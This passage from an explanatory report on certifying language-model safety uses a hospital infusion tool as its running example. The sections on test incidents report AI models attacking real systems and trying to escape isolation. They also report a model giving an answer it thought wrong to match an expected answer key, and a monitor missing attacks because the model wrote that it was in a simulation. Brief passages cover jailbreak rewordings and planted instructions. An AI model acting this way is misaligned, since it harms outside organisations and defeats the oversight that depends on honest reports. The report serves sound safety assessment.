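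The methods erred in different ways. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with such zeros by adjusting each method's results to fit the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but usually overestimated, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more between tokens.

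Which method is best depends on the cost of guessing too low. A simple measure of error treats an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high as equally bad. By that measure, splitting beat the recombination method on all three models. Wu and Hilton's measure penalises low guesses more. If *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

*r* − log *r* − 1

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For estimates off by a factor of 100, the penalties are 3.6 and 94. The recombination method scored best by this measure because it tended to overestimate.

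A certifier would normally prefer the second measure, since an underestimate could put a dangerous tool into service, while an overestimate only delays a good one. But Parulekar and Liu observed the tendency to overestimate in three tiny models and have no evidence that it persists in larger ones. It comes from treating the two parts of the activations as independent when they aren't, and in larger models the same mistake might make estimates too low. Even their true values are uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

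### Splitting answers while the model writes them

Weighted ensemble sampling, first developed for simulating molecules, applies a similar idea to the model's answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026). The original model writes every token, so there is no altered model to build or correct for.

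Suppose the software starts 100 answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, it sorts the unfinished answers into two groups: 2 that look as if they may turn harmful and 98 that look ordinary. It then continues 50 copies from each group and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each copy from the first group therefore weighs 0.0004, and each copy from the second weighs 0.0196. The software repeats this process until the answers are complete, and the total weight of the harmful ones is the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups.

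Poor groups make individual estimates less precise, though. Ideally, the software would group answers by their chance of ending in failure, but learning to predict that takes examples of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if the probability of failure is one in a million, a million ordinary runs supply only one example on average. Liu and colleagues instead group answers first by the model's activations and later by how harmful the text looks so far.

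The method was tested on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For one story opening, the small model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 tries. With the best grouping, each sample was as informative as 2.16 samples from ordinary testing. The figure was 0.38 when grouping by harmfulness alone and 0.18 when grouping at random, so both were worse than not using the method. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the probability it was estimating. A tester who didn't already know the answer would also struggle to tell which grouping was best.

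The Llama results are more accurate, but they are for much more common failures, with probabilities from 0.25% to about 4%. With 1,024 samples, the estimates were off by 14% to 26% in three categories of harmful request, while Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129%.

A more distinctive advantage of the method is that it can reuse old samples when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxic text so that about six times as many answers counted as failures, then reused the samples they already had. Estimates from the versions that grouped answers by activations were off by 1% to 2%, while those from two methods that sample from an altered distribution were off by about 60%. Clinicians may well revise what they consider a dangerous infusion rate, and with this method the hospital wouldn't need to generate new answers each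 time.

### What a certifier could do with an estimate

These estimates are most useful for rejecting a tool early. At five minutes per note, clinicians could mark the dangerous rates for 1,000 notes in about 83 hours, compared with 250,000 hours for the three-million-case test. If the forecast were one dangerous proposal in 10,000 requests, a hundred times the target, the hospital would have good reason to stop, even if the forecast were off by a factor of 20. The developer could then start with the ten worst notes.

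Approving a tool needs much stronger evidence. A test without failures gives an upper bound with a stated confidence, while a forecast is a best guess that may be too low. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work, and Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds. A developer could compensate by tracking the errors in forecasts on similar notes and requiring a margin as large as those errors. For instance, if 5% of past forecasts had been more than a hundred times too low, a tool allowed one failure in a million requests would need a forecast of at most one in 100 million.

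The tester must also specify the dangerous behaviour in advance. This is fairly easy for an infusion rate, because a clinician can say which rates would harm the patient. If the tool also writes advice for the nurse, nobody can list every harmful sentence or omission, so the estimate covers only the failures the tester thought of.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tail follows the fitted line. The line describes risk that rises gradually from typical inputs to the worst ones, and it doesn't account for a separate group of inputs that behave differently. For example, a sample of 1,000 notes could easily miss a rare abbreviation that the model always misreads, and the scores of the other notes might not reveal the problem. This is a realistic concern, since the best model in Google's exam of easy questions mostly failed the same questions on every try.

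The further the line extends beyond the data, the more this matters. If the infusion tool always takes the most probable token, it will avoid a dangerous rate whose probability is below one half as long as a safe rate is more probable. The line in the example reaches one half at about one note in 2.4 billion, which would make the tool look good enough for almost any use. But that figure is extrapolated from 1,000 notes, and Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but confirming that would take billions of requests. For the strictest targets, an assessor would therefore have to trust the line without being able to check it.

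All these methods also assume that the tester knows the mix of inputs the tool will receive. Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their larger sets from the same source, and they warn that real users may change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. They suggest repeating the forecast while the system is in use and correcting it with each month's new notes.

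## When conditions of use differ from the tests

A test measures how a system performs under the conditions in which the test cases were collected. If the notes, users or software later change, the infusion tool's failure rate can rise without any change in its test record. A change in the inputs is called distribution shift.

### A new kind of note

The tool's failure probability is an average over the kinds of note it receives. If the first kind makes up a share *w*₁ of requests and the tool fails dangerously on it with probability *p*₁, and so on for the other kinds, then

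*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose the tool fails dangerously on one in 10 million typed notes, but on one in 10,000 dictated notes because speech recognition garbles some words. If one test note in a thousand is dictated, the tool averages 0.2 dangerous failures per million requests, a fifth of the rate its target allows. Then the hospital buys dictation software, and dictated notes rise to a fifth of the total. With the same model, the average rises to 20 dangerous failures per million requests, or about 40 a year.

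An assessor with no evidence about how the tool handles some kind of note has to allow for it failing on every such note. If these notes make up a share *d* of requests, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate grows to roughly 3/*n* + *d*. Even if the tool never failed on anything else, the hospital would have to guarantee that *d* stayed below one in a million, or two notes a year, which no hospital could do.

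The hospital can narrow the operational design domain instead. It might approve the tool only for typed notes, adult patients and forty listed drugs, and have ordinary software reject everything else. This works for features that a simple program can recognise, such as the drug or the ward, but not for a new abbreviation.

### People who search for the failing input

The bound also assumes that requests are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the worst one available. Angell and colleagues estimated that the worst rewording of one harmful request to Phi-4 was 300 million times more likely to succeed than the original. An attacker who sent that rewording 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with five in a billion for sending the original 1,000 times.

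The attacker may be another AI system. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents planted hidden instructions intended to manipulate AI coding systems. An infusion tool that reads letters from outside the hospital could also encounter planted instructions.

People can also find failures without meaning any harm. If the tool keeps returning an order to a doctor for clarification, the doctor may reword it until the tool accepts it. Each rewording gives the tool another chance to misread the order, and the doctor stops at the first version it accepts. A test that presents each order only once doesn't measure how often repeated rewording leads the tool to accept an order it has misread.

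### Questions the model has seen before

A model can pass a test because its training data included the questions. If the supplier trained on half of the hospital's archive, correct answers on those notes are weak evidence that the model will handle new ones correctly. Only the other half counts, so three million notes processed without an error would support an upper bound on the error rate of two in a million instead of one. The same applies if developers adjusted the prompt until the tool got those notes right.

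Familiar material can hide a model's errors, but it can also cause them. In Google's exam, it led models to miss a changed detail in a well-known question.

Training can also teach a model to give the answer it expects to be marked correct, even when it has worked out a different one. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. A classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of training episodes because the model had argued its way around a constraint. In 15.5% of the flagged episodes, the model was guessing at the answer key. In one, it concluded that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it expected the key to have 6.

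The safest test notes are ones that clinicians wrote after the supplier finished training the model, and that the developers have never used.

### A simulation connected to the real world

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with hacking exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. Its September assessment covers four incidents in which these exercises reached real computers. Each prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems. As is standard for such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its released models.

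Testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, noting that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Models can also mistake real use for a test. In some incidents, they described real systems as part of an exercise and took actions that would have been harmless only if that were true. If a model's behaviour depends on whether it treats a situation as a test, a certifier can apply test results to real use only if the model treats the two alike.

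A model's statements don't reliably show how it is treating a situation. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted making such a strong claim based on what the models had written. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers restarted it partway through the record, with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

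Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Its behaviour depended more on permission, as the researchers found by changing one thing in the record and running the model again:

| Change to the record | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
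| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A test that happened to include the operator's note would have given Opus 4.7 a perfect score.

Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built a simulated one, and in 150 runs Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time. In other scenarios, which the model could complete only by breaking out of its isolated environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of an attack by another company's agents, none of the three attacked. Mythos 5's rate of misbehaviour therefore ranged from 0% to 82%, depending on which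 forbidden shortcut the testers made available.

These figures are not failure probabilities, because the program that ran the scenarios was designed to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users set a model an impossible task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. In every harmful run of the first exercise, the model had also correctly described something in its environment as fake, so the exercise can't show what the model would have done in a real one.

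AISI's own incident is a reason to count misbehaviour in a simulation as evidence. In July 2026, AISI ran hacking exercises with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. As Stokel-Walker reports, the models went beyond the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. This rule is sensible for certification, because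 without it a developer could explain away almost any failed test.

The infusion tool is less exposed to this problem because it reads a note and returns a number, which involves no long task and no forbidden shortcut. But tidy notes about a "Test Patient" differ from real ones, and a tester can't rule out that the difference affects the answers.

### What outside reviewers could conclude

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published in October by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It assessed the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because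 of their training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

Passing an audit is stronger evidence of safety when a dangerous model would be less likely to pass. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model always passes. A pass lowers that estimate only to 8.2% if a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, but to about 0.6% if it would pass 5% of the time. Jurkovic and colleagues are unsure which of these cases is closer to the truth, and more passes from the same audit wouldn't resolve that.

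### Updates

An argument that a model can't do much harm because its abilities are limited may no longer hold once the supplier ships a more capable one. The count of cases without failure also restarts after any change to the software, such as a new model, an extra sentence in the prompt or a new drug database for the infusion tool.

A developer might try to show only that the new version is no worse than the old one. For rare failures, this takes even more cases than testing the new version on its own. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from one in a million to two in a million. The hospital would have to run about 19 million notes through each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

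A harmful change can pass testing, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. A second version left those tasks out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A hospital should be wary of the penalty too, because asking the doctor what "hold" means can be the safest response to an ambiguous note.

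A newer model can also be better overall but worse in a particular case. Anthropic gave nine models records of incidents, each ending at a decisive moment, and checked whether they would proceed. Opus 5 stopped every time in the Mythos 5 incident. In another incident it almost never stopped, while the older Opus 4.6 stopped about 85% of the time. These replays are only a rough guide, since each covered a single step and started from another model's actions.

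### Parts that behave differently together

Tests of one component may not predict what several will do together, even if all of them are copies of the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, with one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 synthetic patient records and two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

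The goals were impossible to meet together. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which already came to an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

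The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than a single agent using the same model. For sepsis, the safety score is the share of cases caught. For the recommender, it is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
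| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. There were 28 sepsis patients, so a gap of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 more of them than the single agent's program did. A tester could not have predicted the gap on one task from the single agent's score or from the gap on the other task.

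On the sepsis task, agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job. The teams tested the finished program less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap, averaged over all five models, from 24 points to 4. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the behaviours caused the gap, because they observed the behaviours and didn't assign them. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only about a sixth of the gap.

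Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole program. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, so the gaps may differ in size elsewhere. Even so, if the infusion tool used separate requests to identify the drug, interpret the order and propose the rate, the hospital would still have to test the three together. The last step might, for example, use a unit of measurement that neither of the others had checked.

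### Six months in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new system receives real inputs and logs its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Nurses would set the pumps as before, without seeing the infusion tool's proposals. This deals with several of the problems above, because the notes are current, arrive in their real proportions, and were not written for a test.

In six months the tool would receive one million notes. If it made no dangerous proposal, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below three in a million, which is three times the target. Reaching the target would take another year. But a bad tool would be very unlikely to get through the first six months:

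| True failure rate | Expected dangerous proposals in six months | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in a million (the target) | 1 | 37% |
| 3 in a million | 3 | 5% |
| 10 in a million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 in a million | 100 | practically zero |

Shadow use is therefore a good way to find out that the earlier tests were badly misleading, but it can't easily distinguish a tool that meets the target from one that is twice as bad.

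Someone still has to identify the dangerous proposals. Reviewing all one million would take clinicians about 83,000 hours at five minutes each. If software flags only the proposals that differ from the rate the nurse set, and 2% do, clinicians have 20,000 to review, which takes about 1,670 hours. If this comparison misses a fifth of the dangerous proposals, the upper bound on their rate rises from 3 to 3.75 in a million.

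A million notes also contain few examples of anything unusual. If 2% concern newborns, the tool will have handled 20,000 notes about them, and the bound for newborns alone is 1.5 in 10,000, or 150 times the target. A drug that the hospital introduces in the last month will hardly appear.

Shadow mode can't show how people will change their behavior once the tool is live. Doctors may write shorter notes when they know software will read them, and nurses may stop working out the rate themselves. Shadow mode also works better for a tool that makes separate proposals than for an agent that acts in steps. An agent's second step depends on the result of its first, so if nobody carries out the first step, the tester has to simulate the result. This raises the same doubts about simulation as the Anthropic case.

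### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the hospital starts with one ward and adds others only while the results stay good. The 3/*n* bound gives a rough rule for how fast to expand. After *n* requests without a dangerous failure, the expected number of dangerous failures in the next *m* requests could, at 95% confidence, be as high as

3*m*/*n*

If each stage is ten times as large as all earlier use combined, the hospital accepts that the next stage could produce up to 30 dangerous proposals on average. To keep that average to at most one, a stage can be no larger than a third of all earlier use. Six months in shadow mode without a dangerous proposal would therefore justify a live stage of about 333,000 requests, or two months at full volume. The hospital could start with far fewer requests, which would expose fewer patients to risk but provide little new evidence.

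The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. Suppose it will withdraw the tool if there is a third dangerous proposal within the first million live requests. A tool that exactly meets its target has an 8% chance of being withdrawn. One that makes dangerous proposals at ten times the target rate will, on average, make its third after about 300,000 requests, in less than two months. Without a rule, a hospital that has come to rely on the tool may find reasons to keep using it.

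### Near misses and field monitoring

Dangerous failures are too rare to show quickly that a tool is getting worse, so engineers also count near misses, such as a harmful proposal that a nurse corrected or a fixed dose limit blocked. They may also set safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits chosen so that crossing one would undermine a particular claim in the safety case. For example, the hospital could track how often nurses change the proposed rate, or how many notes contain abbreviations that never appeared in the tests.

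Suppose there are a hundred minor errors for every dangerous proposal. A tool that met its target would produce about 17 minor errors a month. If its failure rate doubled, that number would rise to about 33, and the hospital would probably notice within a month or two. Dangerous proposals would rise only from two a year to four, and the hospital could need years to confirm that increase. But counting minor errors works only if the ratio stays the same. If the tool started to misread "hold", it could produce more dangerous proposals with no increase in minor errors.

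Field monitoring can miss failures too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. The search had left out a set of records in which the model also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

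Anthropic also tried its existing log-reading monitor on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor, also a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning from the log, the monitor flagged about 50%. According to Stokel-Walker, AISI had no purpose-built live monitoring for its tests and discovered its incident because general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. A hospital can check its field monitoring by planting failures, as it would with an automated grader.

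### Testing again after a change

A log of real notes reduces the work of checking an update. The hospital can run a million logged notes through the old and new versions of the model and send clinicians only the notes on which the two versions' proposals differ. If 0.5% differ, the review takes about 420 hours. For the rest, the earlier review still applies, including any mistakes in it.

Running the new version on the log shows only how it handles last year's notes, so it should still go through a period of shadow use. The log also becomes less useful as a test if developers keep using it to correct the prompt or train the model, because the system is then tested on notes it has already been adjusted to handle. To prevent this, a hospital can keep part of the log from the developers.

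Some suppliers change a model without changing its name. A hospital that uses the model needs a contract that fixes the version, or at least requires the supplier to announce changes. Otherwise, the hospital may not know that its test evidence is out of date.

### Harms that must never happen once

Learning from operation works for the infusion tool only because its target allows a few dangerous proposals and a nurse may catch them. In a flight control system, the first dangerous failure may cause a crash. If a fleet flies three million hours in its first year without a catastrophe, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophic failures is below one in a million hours. That upper bound is a thousand times the allowed rate, and at the same number of flying hours it would permit an average of up to three crashes in the second year.

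Near misses can give earlier warning if the fault causes minor problems before serious ones. But a language model can handle nearly every input well and fail completely on a few, possibly without any near misses first.

Testing an agent can itself cause harm. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during safety tests, and the company believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. After its own incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. If a single failure is unacceptable, testers need to have the protection in place before the model's first test, and they can't wait to see what the model does to find out whether it works.

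## Proving or inspecting the model instead of testing it

Tests, forecasts and operating records all come from running a system and observing it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that for the strictest safety claims, engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Nobody understands a language model that well. Researchers are trying to find a substitute for that understanding, either by proving mathematically that a model has some property or by inspecting its internal computation.

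### Bounding a small network by hand

Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that turn up once in a billion requests, whereas a test covers only one input.

A very small neural network shows how this works. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each be any number from −1 to 1. Each of its two neurons adds or subtracts the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero:

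*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The output is *h*₁ + *h*₂. Suppose an output above 3 is dangerous. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so testing cannot cover them all.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the output between 0 and 4. The limit is 3, so this range doesn't show whether the output can exceed it. The range is too wide because the method treats the two neurons as independent. The output could reach 4 only if *x*₂ were 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the same weakness with almost the same sums.

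A more expensive method considers separately each combination of neurons that can be above zero:

| Neurons above zero | Output | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| Only *h*₁ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Only *h*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The output therefore never exceeds 2, and the network is safe for every input.

The first method is sound but incomplete, which means it never proves a false claim but may fail to prove a true one. The second always reaches an answer eventually, but a network with 300 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern tools combine the two and split a problem into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. Loose bounds get much worse in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for part of a calculation, the final bounds moved by less than 6 in four-layer networks, but by at least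 750 in a six-layer one.

### The largest networks with proofs

Researchers in neural network verification hold an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved that the network had the property in question in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

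The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Qwen3-235B, the language model that gave 80 different replies to one prompt, has about 1,700 times as many. Many of the questions were about whether a picture would keep its label if every pixel changed slightly. Others were about physical quantities. For example, 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers that describe the situation. Engineers can use those five numbers to specify which advice is acceptable.

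Language models are transformers, a type of network that is especially hard to verify. The competition's main transformer benchmark used image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters, and its designers had reduced them to two or three layers to make proofs feasible. A text benchmark used a network with about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences, including medical questions, into two classes. The proofs didn't cover the step in which a separate language model converted the sentences into numbers.

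Transformers are hard to verify partly because they use exponentials and divisions. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that tools based on linear arithmetic can't represent these exactly and have to replace them with upper and lower bounds. Transformers also multiply numbers from one token by numbers from another, which makes the bounds even looser.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closest to a proof about a complete language model. They tried to certify that the most probable next token from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would stay the same if the numbers representing the prompt changed slightly, and they succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. But by their own calibration, these changes were at most 7% as large as the smallest change caused by swapping a token, so each certificate covered only one real text. The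 method also estimates one source of error by sampling and doubles the estimate to be safe, so the result isn't strictly a proof.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that proving a property for all texts up to a given length without looking inside the model would, in the worst case, take about as many queries as there are texts. The paper's own method does use the model's internal structure, but it covers only transformers with a single layer.

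The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example, including the winner, which did so once. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce proofs that another program can check.

Even a perfect verifier might be of little use for the infusion tool. It would have to prove that the tool never proposes a dangerous rate for any possible note, which is probably false for a language model. The tool's actual target is a limit on how often it proposes a dangerous rate. Proving that the tool meets this target would require a mathematical description of which notes doctors write and how often, as well as the missing specification of the right answer to each.

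### What a robustness certificate promises

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) observes that proofs about the computation of large language models are infeasible, so the available guarantees mostly cover other things, such as the software around the model. One available guarantee is certified robustness. A certificate guarantees that the answer to one input will stay the same under every change in a stated set, such as replacing up to three words with synonyms.

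The usual method is randomised smoothing. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version that makes many copies of a text, replaces random words in each with similar ones, and runs the model on all of them. The system then gives the most common answer.

The guarantee is easiest to calculate if the software deletes words instead. Suppose it deletes each word with probability 0.9, and the model answers "stop" for 95% of the copies. An attacker then adds *k* words to the original text. All the added words disappear from a share 0.9ᵏ of the copies, which are then indistinguishable from copies of the original. The share of "stop" answers is therefore at least

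0.95 × 0.9ᵏ

With six added words this is 50.5%, so "stop" keeps its majority whatever the words are and wherever the attacker puts them. With seven it is 45%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to models of any size. (In practice, the 95% is an estimate from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.)

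*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar certificates for masked words, synonyms, and text that an attacker inserts or adds at the end. None of these certificates covers every way a doctor might reword an order.

The guarantee requires giving the model only a tenth of the words in each copy. The note to continue heparin differs from the note to stop it by the words "not" and "there", and both words would remain in only 1% of the copies.

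For these notes, a guarantee that the model gives the same answer whatever two words somebody adds would be harmful. Adding two words to the stop note can change the correct rate from 0 to 12 ml/h, so the model would be guaranteed to get one of the notes wrong. Robustness is desirable only for changes that don't affect the right answer, and somebody has to understand the note to know which changes those are.

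A certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right. A model that reads every "hold" as an order to keep the pump running could have an excellent certificate for its wrong answer to the stop note. Similarly, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* says that how well a detector of harmful requests handles added text, even with a certificate, depends closely on its accuracy on the original text.

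Researchers can account for correctness by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a network gets right and provably still gets right when the input changes slightly. One image classifier in the 2026 competition classified about 84% of pictures correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66% even for very small changes to the pixels. Calculating certified accuracy also requires knowing the correct answers, which aren't available for a new infusion note.

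### Inspecting the computation

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to translate the model's activations into a short list of features that people can label. An assessor might hope to use these features to confirm, for instance, that the infusion tool stopped the heparin because of the bleeding.

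Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these features are in five families of small open models. In one example, the main features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a slight rewording they concerned workplace culture. For one of the second networks trained on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left about 8 of the 20 most active features in place in the worst layer, and a full paraphrase left about 2. The best of the nine combinations of model and second network kept about 16 after one word was replaced with a synonym.

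Some of this instability comes from the models. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the versions with one synonym swapped in, and a faithful list of features should reflect that. Ladner and Althoff also retrained a second network to follow GPT-2 more closely, and the largest mismatch that their verifier couldn't rule out fell by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that the feature would stay active. Their proofs cover one layer at a time because current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

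A mechanism that researchers observe in one prompt may also be less dependable than it looks. Attention heads are components that select which tokens a model draws on, and earlier researchers had identified two of them in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated tokens. Zhang and colleagues checked both heads on 60 sentences with repeated names. For one head, they could certify in all 60 sentences that it would keep selecting the same token under very small changes to the input. For the other, they could certify this in only one sentence.

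In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) altered a model about the size of GPT-2 so that properties of its mechanism could be proved. Somani replaced several standard operations with simpler ones and attention heads with short, readable programs. The altered model included a path of three connections that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Software proved in about a minute that the path chooses correctly for 1,280 listed prompts. Running the prompts would have shown nearly as much, except that the proof also covers small changes to the model's internal numbers. Somani emphasises that the proof applies to the altered model, not the original. A similar task with brackets needed all 144 attention heads.

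At present, interpretability helps a safety case more by finding problems than by ruling them out. If a feature suggests that the infusion tool confuses two units, testers know which notes to try next. Angell and colleagues also made rare failures easier to sample by altering models. But if an assessor finds no dangerous feature, the second network may just lack a feature for the danger, as Ladner and Althoff warn. They also cite research in which two such networks learned different features from the same model and data.

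### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose proving that an AI system's effects on the world are safe. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification. The proof may put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

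For an infusion pump, the world model could be a set of equations for how a drug builds up in the blood, and the specification could be a maximum concentration. The verifier would prove that a proposed series of infusion rates keeps the concentration below that maximum for every patient within a stated range of weights and kidney function. Because the proof is about the rates, nobody has to understand the language model that proposed them.

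Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative. They think preventing faults by design requires a strong understanding of a system's context and requirements, and a way to ensure that the developers have implemented them correctly. They consider this currently infeasible for AI. The stop note shows part of the problem. Rates of 0 and 12 ml/h might both keep the heparin below its maximum concentration, so the verifier would accept either. It could reject 12 only if the world model included the patient's bleeding and what the doctor meant by "hold".

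Supporters can reply that a world model only has to cover the hazards of one job. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves discuss using a world model and conventional calculations to keep a system's behaviour acceptable. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the world engineers can describe accurately. They can probably describe a drug's concentration well enough, but a doctor's intentions are much harder to describe.

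### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about software have also been rare because they take so much work. Engineers can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel then checks every step. In 2025, von Hippel and Miyazono still considered it an open question whether AI could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software.

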